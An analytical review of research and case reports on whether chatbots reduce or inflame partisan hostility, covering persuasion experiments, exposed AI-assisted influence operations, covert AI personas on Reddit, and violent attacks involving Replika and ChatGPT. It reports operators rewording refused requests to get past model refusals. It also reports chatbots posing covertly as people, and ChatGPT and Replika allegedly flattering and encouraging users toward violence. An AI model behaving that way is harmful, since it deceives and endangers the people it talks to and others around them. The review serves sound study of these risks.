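Several experiments have used chatbots to change partisan animosity, nearly always to reduce it. Researchers usually measure animosity with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

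*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans. In one, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes asking a chatbot playing a typical Republican about environmental policy, debating cats and dogs with another chatbot, or playing the arcade game Space Invaders. Those who had discussed politics then rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 in the cats-and-dogs group and 17.1 in the Space Invaders group. The political conversation therefore raised ratings by about 12 points, while chatting with an AI had no effect by itself. In another study, people from both parties became 4.3 points warmer after talking to a chatbot from the other side, but this study had no comparison group.

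The effect carried over slightly to behaviour. Participants chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and contemplating their own death for three minutes. Of those who had discussed immigration for five minutes with the chatbot from the other side, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

Most of the warmth soon disappeared. In the last study, Democrats who had talked to the Republican chatbot were 9.75 points warmer than the control group straight after the chat but only about 1 point warmer a week later, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers combined these results with those from a follow-up of the Space Invaders study, a small effect remained, mainly among the most extreme partisans.

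In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Americans to choose a political issue and explain their position, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Before the conversation, people rated their own party about 47 points warmer than the other. The table shows how that gap changed compared with the group whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them.

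| The chatbot's party and opinion | Change in the gap | Main reason | At least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, agreed | Used as the baseline | – | – |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | People felt cooler towards their own party | No clear difference |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | People felt warmer towards the other party | No clear difference |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | People felt warmer towards the other party | No clear difference |

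The last result is doubtful, because it vanished when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suspect that the chatbot's civility was partly responsible, since they had instructed it to stay civil whatever it argued. Nobody's position on the issue moved much in any group. One narrower effect did last the month. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party's views were further from their own.

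The baseline in Kim and colleagues' experiment was a chatbot that took the user's side and agreed with everything, which is probably what a bad actor would build. No version raised animosity above that baseline, but without a group that chatted about something unpolitical, the results don't show whether the agreeable chatbot itself raised animosity. If it had widened the gap by 3 points, the chatbot from the other party that disagreed would have left people roughly where they started, and the table would look exactly the same.

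People were also most satisfied with the agreeable chatbot from their own party, and trusted AI more after talking to it than after talking to any of the others. If the same is true of commercial products, the chatbots that reduce hostility will struggle to compete with this one, which doesn't.

*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports an experiment by Walter that compared a version of GPT-4o that encouraged moderate views on American support for Ukraine with one that confirmed whatever people thought. The first version brought some people's positions closer together, and part of this effect remained a month later, but it made only a modest difference to how they felt about the other party. Again, part of the difference between the versions may have come from the confirming one making people more extreme. Here it was mostly opinions that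 changed, whereas in the study by Kim and colleagues feelings changed and opinions did not, so opinions and animosity don't always change together.

### Could a chatbot make hostility worse?

The chatbots in these studies worked partly by contradicting stereotypes. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that their Republican chatbot expressed less enthusiasm for environmentally friendly products than real Republicans did, scoring 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with their average of 3.7. It still made Democrats' beliefs more accurate, because Democrats had expected Republicans to score even lower. A chatbot playing an opponent nastier than people already imagine could presumably have the reverse effect. On the covert-persona route, the chatbot might run an account that poses as a southerner and sneers at northerners who complain about their clinic.

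No published experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot can be used to make people hate another group or support violence. A few studies have tested closely related questions.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed more open to persuasion, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This evidence comes from reading the conversations rather than from a randomized comparison, so it is only suggestive. If it is right, a chatbot could harden extremists' views just by contradicting them. However, the disagreeing chatbots studied by Kim and colleagues had no such effect on average.

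In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one AI model tried to persuade another, and the second model's stated views became more extreme. It also became more hostile to opponents and more willing to give time and money, and to go to war. Support for violent protest at first fell whether or not the first model was trying to persuade, but after about ten turns it was slightly higher with persuasion than without. The experiment can suggest patterns to look for in people, such as an effect that appears only in long conversations. But a model's answers are weak evidence of what a person would do, because a model has no job to lose, can't get hurt and is trained to go along with whoever it is talking to.

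In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found it "really easy" to get leading models of the time to argue for harmful beliefs or illegal acts simply by asking. Newer models may refuse more often.

Two experiments measured support for violence, but both used chatbots that stayed civil or tried to calm people down. Kim and colleagues found no change in any group. Costello and colleagues, whose chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about the assassination of Charlie Kirk, also found none. Support for political violence averaged 12.1 out of 100 among people who talked to it and 12.0 among those who talked about something else. Support was already so low that a calming chatbot had very little room to reduce it. An inflammatory one would have had far more room to increase it, so these results can't show that it would fail to do so.

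Research ethics explain much of the gap. University ethics committees weigh a study's possible harm against what it might teach, and researchers normally need participants' consent and must explain any deception afterwards. These safeguards work for experiments on conspiracy theories, where a second conversation can undo the damage within minutes, but much less well for experiments on hatred. If an experiment succeeded in making people more hostile and a participant later attacked somebody, the victim would never have agreed to take part. A correction might also miss participants who close the survey early. A responsible committee would be very unlikely to approve such an experiment, and would be right to refuse.

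The published evidence therefore includes good experiments on chatbots that reduce hostility but none on chatbots that aim to increase it. Malicious actors, unlike researchers, don't need an ethics committee's approval to try this. Researchers could still study the risk safely by comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, since people already use agreeable chatbots every day, or by letting participants decide how to divide a few pounds between their own group and another. Such experiments would detect a small rise in hostility while the stakes were still low.

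### Averages and the few who riot

Petition experiments show that a short conversation can get people to do something they would otherwise not have done, but not that it can get them to do something they think is wrong. Thermometer ratings have a different weakness, because disliking a group is a long way from attacking it. Kim and colleagues point to earlier research in which interventions that reduced partisan animosity often left support for undemocratic practices unchanged. Increasing hostility may likewise have little effect on such support or on behaviour, so a chatbot that made northerners dislike southerners by another 5 points might not cause any violence or damage.

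Even when average support for violence is 12 out of 100, a few people may have chosen 100. Some of them may have been careless or joking, and some people who do support violence will not admit it to a researcher.

Even if participants answered honestly, an experiment could be too small to detect a rare effect. Suppose one person in 1,000 is ready to join a riot and a chatbot doubles that to two. An experiment with 500 people in each group would expect an average of 0.5 potential rioters in one group and one in the other, a difference too small for any statistical test to detect reliably. Among the 6,000 regular users of the invented town's app, the same change would raise the number of potential rioters from six to twelve.

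## Exposed influence operations: what bad actors have done with chatbots

When an influence operation writes its posts with ChatGPT or Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic has a record of its instructions. Both companies publish case reports based on these records. The reports show what people have tried to do outside experiments. In most of the cases, the operation used the chatbot as a writing assistant. The scenario requires a chatbot that talks to its victims, so it matters in each case whether any of the people targeted talked with an AI, and whether they knew it.

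### How operations come to light

The company behind a chatbot can often detect an influence operation before its audience sees it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that operators use the chatbot before they post on social networks, so the company may catch a campaign while they are still preparing it. Investigators read the instructions given to the chatbot, then look for matching text online. Some cases begin with a tip, as when OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity in Kenya, which led to a user who was requesting political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

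Each company sees only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person also used it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a programme with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own machines. OpenAI learned about the programme only because the person used ChatGPT to edit these reports.

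An operator who downloads an open-weight model and writes their own progress reports would leave no such trail, so the exposed cases probably overrepresent careless operators. Early bans also make operations look weaker than they might have become, because a campaign that loses its accounts in its first month doesn't have time to build an audience. However, Anthropic says it picks its most notable and novel cases, which makes typical misuse look more sophisticated than it is. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, so the published cases can't show how common or successful such operations are.

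The companies also hedge when they say who was responsible, because they can see what language a user writes in and what the user asks for, but seldom who is paying. Even the requests can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an attack.

Operators' own claims also need checking. Anthropic found a company in Istanbul selling an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake accounts and a dashboard that recorded millions of views and likes. Those figures came from the company's software, and Anthropic couldn't verify them.

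### Measuring how far an operation spread

Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to compare operations of very different kinds. In simplified form, its levels are:

| Level | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond its own community |
| 2 | Several platforms with no spread to real communities, or one platform with some spread |
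| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences |
| 4 | Media outlets beyond social networks carry the material |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

OpenAI's 2024 report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. By autumn 2026, AI companies had reported a few operations that scored 4 and one that scored 5.

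The levels leave room for judgement. Anthropic gave a 3 to a Bangladeshi operation that mass-produced fake news videos, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that showed them. That sounds more like a 2 under the scale's wording. An operation can also get a 5 when a politician responds to its story only to deny it.

### Comments about electricity bills and tariffs

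OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, the operators, probably employees of a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments, wanted Americans to blame AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write short comments in English and to produce comic strips about electricity prices, based on reporting by a genuine regional newspaper. Accounts pretending to be ordinary Americans posted this material, often next to links to real news. The operators also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them.

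The operators of the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign tried to portray the US as a bully in trade and technology policy. They asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. A connected network on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, although OpenAI's models don't seem to have written those posts.

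Hardly anybody noticed either campaign. OpenAI scored the tariff campaign at 1 and found no meaningful spread for the data centre campaign. People who came across the posts saw a comment or a cartoon and did not talk to an AI.

Even if the data-centre campaign had found an audience, its effect would have been hard to measure, because many Americans were already worried about their electricity bills and any anger that followed couldn't easily be attributed to the campaign. OpenAI also has a stake in this debate, since it needs data centres and was a target of the false claims about stolen data. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but they don't show that opposition to data centres is a Chinese invention. OpenAI said the operators tried to exploit existing concerns.

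### An institute full of borrowed experts

The International Burke Institute presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia had been promoting it. The institute's main product was a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and criticised Western countries. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

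AI had a small part in this. ChatGPT wrote posts advertising the articles on five platforms, and replies to real users of the newsletter site Substack, typically with a request to follow the institute. It didn't write the articles or the index. The replies were the closest thing to conversation in this case, but they came from an account with the institute's name and logo and were meant to win subscribers.

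Most posts got few views, while connected Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of level 3 and offered no evidence that anyone had changed their mind about Russia.

The institute rejected the accusation, insisting in response to an article in Le Monde that it is a legitimate think tank (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also found that the website listed experts who had died before the institute existed, and spoke to one author who hadn't known that the site was using her name. Brandt, the former head of a US government centre on foreign influence, points out in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that nobody put their name to the denial. The denial also didn't address UNICEF's statement that it was not a partner of the institute. The denial is therefore weak, but a few real people in Israel may have represented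 the institute at conferences, and OpenAI couldn't establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Brandt adds that, according to Meta, the operators tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic websites. Those papers could in principle mislead a chatbot that searches the web, but there is no evidence that the operators intended this.

### Front organisations in Latin America and invented journalists

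OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers the two most successful operations the company had reported. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research centre in Latin America. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and sometimes to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The centre hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the researchers produced much of the centre's published work themselves.

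The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts that someone then recorded. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one fake clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. The group released another in May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied this.

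Of OpenAI's cases, the Bolivian clip probably comes closest to the scenario's last step, stirring up social unrest. The operators chose a moment when protests were already under way and a claim that would frighten a whole city. Officials denied the rumour, but that only shows they thought it was worth answering. The published accounts don't connect the clip to anything the protesters did.

The operation received its rating of 5 for a chain of events that began in Peru. The operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority there and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera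 from entering the country. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their claims are poor evidence without independent confirmation.

OpenAI called the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven journalists, who offered articles about the war between the US and Iran to small and medium-sized news sites. ChatGPT polished the articles and helped with the messages to editors. About a dozen outlets ran almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, including republished ones. That is about one a month for each invented journalist, which a freelance writer could manage without AI, so ChatGPT's help with language probably mattered more than any gain in speed. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation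 would have struggled a few years earlier to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

One of the invented journalists didn't need an editor's approval to post in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, because anyone can sign up and post there. The operation scored 4. One outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but Johnson reports that the articles often attracted few comments or reactions. Follower counts don't show how many people read or believed an article.

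### Borrowed audiences and what AI adds

OpenAI compared the campaigns mentioned in the operators' reports and found that false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than those spread by fake accounts. The comparison covers only a few campaigns, and the operators may have saved their best stories for the press. Anthropic similarly found that, among the operations it caught, those that used state media reached the largest real audiences. One of the outlets, a radio station in the Central African Republic, broadcast Russian talking points every day as local news.

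A false story carried by a newspaper or radio station benefits from the outlet's audience and reputation, which a new account lacks. An outsider who plants a false claim in an honest chatbot's sources benefits from the chatbot's audience and reputation in the same way.

AI makes content easier to produce, but it doesn't make anyone read it. LAist quotes Nimmo making this point in 2024, and later evidence mostly supports him. In one operation OpenAI described in February 2026, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, apparently because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write in *Cheap Tricks* (2025) that researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, but the cases mainly showed more speed and scale.

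Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. More articles of the same quality help a propagandist only if people visit the site. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, thinks AI can improve the quality of propaganda as well as increase its quantity, but regards the effect on public opinion as an open question.

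### Accounts that answer back

A few operations have gone beyond writing posts. Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a 2023 paper from the Observatory on Social Media, describes a network of more than 1,000 fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts. The accounts also posted stolen pictures, and much of their conversation was with one another. They promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news websites, and their aim seems to have been commercial. The researchers found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals. Software for recognising AI-written text couldn't tell the accounts from human ones, although their coordinated behaviour showed that they were fake.

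In 2025 Anthropic reported that a company selling political influence as a service had run more than 100 invented personas. The company used Claude to write the personas' comments and to decide when they should comment, like or share. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes how the operators kept a file on each persona's activity and developing political views, so that the persona stayed consistent for months. When real users accused a persona of being a bot, it often replied with a joke. The operators preferred steady contact to viral posts, which fits the theory that relationships change minds, but nobody measured whether the personas changed anyone's mind.

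Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that internal documents leaked to researchers suggest GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to a podcast summary from Lawfare, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, draws up psychological profiles and creates personas that are hard to detect. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links the company's public platform to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. If so, bans by OpenAI or Anthropic would not affect the platform.

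The GoLaxy documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell, but weaker evidence that its personas talked to anyone, because company documents can exaggerate, especially if they are meant to impress a customer. Some of the work they describe concerns Hong Kong's protests in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't have depended on today's kind of chatbot.

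Anthropic describes a much clearer case from 2026, which it links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know an AI was involved. The operators also used nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people, and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

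This case matches several parts of the scenario. The contacts already trusted the activist, so the operators didn't have to spend a year earning that trust, and they could use what people said in the conversations to write later messages. Anthropic published no evidence that the operation changed anyone's beliefs or actions, and the contacts may have already agreed with the activist. The operation scored only 2 on the Breakout Scale, which reflects a weakness of the scale. It measures spread, so it would not count a private conversation that completely convinced someone.

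Criminals have automated conversations too. In another of OpenAI's cases from February 2026, scammers who were very likely in Cambodia bought social media adverts aimed at young Indonesian men. The adverts linked to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service and sent the men on to Telegram. There, staff and automated messages built up trust, then a human "mentor" used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the men for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but couldn't verify the scammers' own figures.

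The scammers built a chatbot to work against the people it talked to and disguised it as a woman. They left the most demanding part, getting the money, to staff. Perhaps they thought a person would do it better, or perhaps the model would have refused.

### Have AI swarms appeared?

Researchers fear AI swarms because many seemingly independent accounts can fake agreement. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) found no clear evidence that anyone is running fully autonomous swarms at scale. Schroeder was also the lead author of an earlier warning about swarms, written with a different team.

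Part of their contribution is to say what falls short of one. A thousand accounts that repost messages on a fixed schedule do not qualify, because they don't adapt to how people react, and neither does a person who uses AI to run 50 accounts, because the person is still in charge. The paper arranges operations on four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Cases that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | The data-centre and tariff campaigns, Bogus Bylines |
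| Coordinated personas | Gives many accounts distinct identities, mostly under human direction | The 2023 botnet, the influence service of 2025 |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | None clearly, though GoLaxy's documents describe something like it |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also revises its own intermediate goals | None |

The cases in the last column fit their levels only roughly, because published accounts rarely describe how much the operators supervised. The 2025 influence service could belong one level higher, since Claude chose when its personas would act.

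Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that mix people and AI to come before autonomous ones. People supply local knowledge and accounts with an established reputation, while AI supplies volume and translation. The Iranian activist's account fits that description well. A successful swarm would be hard to recognise, so the lack of evidence for one is only moderately reassuring. But Yang and Menczer found that large numbers of coordinated accounts leave patterns, so a big swarm that had run for years would probably have left some trace.

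### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In the best-known test of covert AI personas on real people, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum with millions of members, between late 2024 and early 2025. People post an opinion on the forum, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose comment changes their mind. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some were generic, while others drew on a second model's guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. The researchers said they had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it.

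Their draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. Personalised comments did little better than generic ones, which is consistent with the small effect that personal information had in the political persuasion experiments. The draft also reported that no users had said they suspected AI was writing the comments.

The comparison with humans somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the human baseline included everyone who left a comment, and many people on a forum write two hurried sentences. The posters had also come to hear opposing arguments, unlike most people who read a comment section. Giving a delta takes no effort and doesn't show that the new opinion lasted. Even so, the AI did well in a real forum, where people were free to ignore its comments. This partly counters the objection that persuasion experiments work only because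 participants are paid to pay attention.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts had posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, which the moderators found especially offensive. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. According to the moderators, the team later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

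The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify the deception. But other researchers have since tested covert persuasion on people who had at least agreed to join a study, which weakens the case for doing so without consent. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The results therefore never went through peer review, and the draft remains the only account of them.

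### Who was really talking to a chatbot?

The cases differ most in how much contact the targets had with the AI.

| Case | What targets received | Did they converse with an AI? | Did they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre and tariff campaigns | Comments and cartoons | No | – |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts and some replies | Barely | Apparently not |
| Dark Clark | Fake documents, recordings and events | No | – |
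| Bogus Bylines | Articles, with pitches for editors | No, though editors may have exchanged AI-written messages | Apparently not |
| Influence service of 2025 | Comments and replies from personas | Yes | No, though some suspected it |
| Iranian activist's account | Private messages | Yes | Apparently not |
| Dating scam | Chat with a "receptionist" | Yes | Apparently not |
| Reddit experiment | Comments on their own posts | Briefly, if they replied | No |

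None of these cases involved a target knowingly using a chatbot that a bad actor had built to mislead them about politics. Every operation that held real conversations disguised the AI as a person. The cases closest to the scenario in this report are therefore those that used covert personas, and no effect on people's beliefs has been measured in the political ones.

Some bad actors taint the sources that chatbots draw on in order to reach people who knowingly use chatbots. The Pravda network is one example, and a group of fake local news sites covering 14 American states is another. Researchers think these local sites are meant to make chatbots favour certain candidates, according to *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026).

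The nearest known example of the purpose-built route is probably the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025. Chinese chatbots that follow state censorship rules are another partial match. Neither resembles an app used to win a town's trust over a year. One reason no such app is known may be that operators who want quick results have no use for a plan that takes a year. But such an app could also run for a long time unnoticed, particularly if it used an open-weight model and misled people on only one subject.

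One of Anthropic's cases shows that a bad actor could easily write the messages for an influence operation. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, and often had it rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real people.

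### What bans can stop

When OpenAI or Anthropic finds an operation, it closes the accounts, usually shares its findings with other companies and builds detectors for similar behaviour. These investigations can expose much more of an operation than its AI-written content. OpenAI's investigation of some promotional posts led to the Burke Institute, and Meta then removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such findings regularly, as social media companies already do, because AI companies see activity that governments and social networks may miss.

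Bans hinder determined operators but seldom stop them. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes Russians who came back after an earlier ban and also used other companies' tools to make videos. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake news used 29 Claude accounts. Operators in countries where a chatbot is unavailable connect through a VPN, which hides their location.

The model's refusals have similar limits. The Russian operator at the radio station in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator used anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected someone, but the propaganda continued. In the Malaysian case, the operators reworded refused requests in milder terms.

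Account bans should work best against operators who talk to victims through a provider's model, because closing the account stops every conversation, at least until the operator finds another model. Bans do nothing against operators who run a downloaded model. The progress reports from Chinese law enforcement and the GoLaxy documents suggest that some of the best-funded operations already use downloaded models.

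## From messages to unrest: case reports and studies of earlier violence

Investigators usually discover influence operations from the sender's side and rarely learn what the targets did next. Criminal cases start with an act of violence, after which police and lawyers go through what the attacker had read and written. In a few cases this included thousands of messages to a chatbot. These records concern people who meant to do serious harm, whom no experiment could include. But they cover only people who acted, so they can't show how many others had similar conversations and hurt nobody.

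### Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on Replika, an app that lets people design an artificial friend or partner. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, which is over 200 a day.

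In the exchanges described in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), the chatbot encouraged Chail's attack but apparently also helped to stop it. Chail told it that he was an assassin. When he later asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. Three days before the break-in, it reassured him about going after his target earlier than planned, and on Christmas Eve it agreed that the two of them would be united in death. But on 11 December it had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it, and the judge accepted that explanation.

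The timeline limits how much of Chail's plan can be attributed to the chatbot. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He applied for military and police jobs that spring, partly to get closer to the Royal Family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika until 2 December. Hilliard also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before his psychosis, which began in September at the earliest.

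The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. The psychiatrists in the case disagreed about whether he had been psychotic, but one who was treating him thought his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement, and one instructed by the prosecution thought it might have reinforced his intentions. Chail said that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. But he had heard a female voice since childhood and came to believe that the voice and the chatbot were the same person, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot added.

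Sarai was an ordinary commercial Replika companion that nobody had set up to radicalise Chail, and he already had the weapon. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the case to argue that the danger from chatbots manipulated by extremists isn't purely theoretical, but these facts make it weak evidence for that claim. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has also warned that chatbots could radicalise people, but GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has questioned how much evidence supports the warning.

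### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. She had exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (2026). Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI, and their court filings quote some of the conversations.

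According to the main allegations described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), ChatGPT wrote scenes of mass killing that resembled the later attack, treated more than 100 questions about weapons and explosives as routine, and told the user that an attack would make her famous. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. When she opened a second one, ChatGPT allegedly congratulated her on getting round the ban.

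The plaintiffs have an incentive to quote the worst passages, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. But if the quotations are fair, ChatGPT went much further than Replika, because it offered practical help as well as approval and did so for months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

Other factors were involved here too. Police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The filings can't show whether she would have attacked anyway, and they contain no suggestion that an outsider had tampered with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's alleged behaviour looks like extreme sycophancy.

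Unlike in the scenario, ChatGPT seems to have had this effect by accident, and on one user. The case is still worrying because a bad actor might be able to produce the same effect deliberately in many users. But they would first have to find people already close to violence. Chail and the Tumbler Ridge attacker also both acted alone, so neither case shows a chatbot bringing a crowd together.

### Why counting cases doesn't settle the matter

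Most other recent cases involve chatbots helping people prepare attacks, and offer little evidence about persuasion. People who ask for such help have usually chosen their aim already. ChatGPT helped to plan the attack outside Donald Trump's hotel in Las Vegas, according to *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) adds attacks in Palm Springs and at Florida State University. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

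The Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026) describes a teenager who had just turned 14 when he began preparing a terrorist attack in 2024. He admitted using AI for his plans, but reportedly told the court that he first came across extremist material on TikTok. If that is right, he got his ideology from social media and used the chatbot later.

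In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with extremists, counts more than 30 public cases worldwide and links them to over 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*.

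These figures measure chatbot use, which rises as chatbots become more common. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, most by people acting alone or in small groups. If one person carried out each attack and 40% of people like them used chatbots regularly, about 18 of the 45 attackers would be regular users even if chatbots had no effect on anybody. To show an effect, researchers would at least need to find that attackers used chatbots more than otherwise similar people who attacked nobody. Even then, isolation might explain both the chatbot use and the violence. The published counts could also be too low, because investigators may not look for chatbot conversations in every case.

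The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand, has begun to test motivation more directly. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, who worked on the foundation's Elevate benchmark. In some scenarios a user asks about an extremist cause, and in others a user brings the chatbot a grievance. Human judges decide whether the chatbot made matters worse, for example by endorsing the ideology or introducing it unprompted. A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail it.

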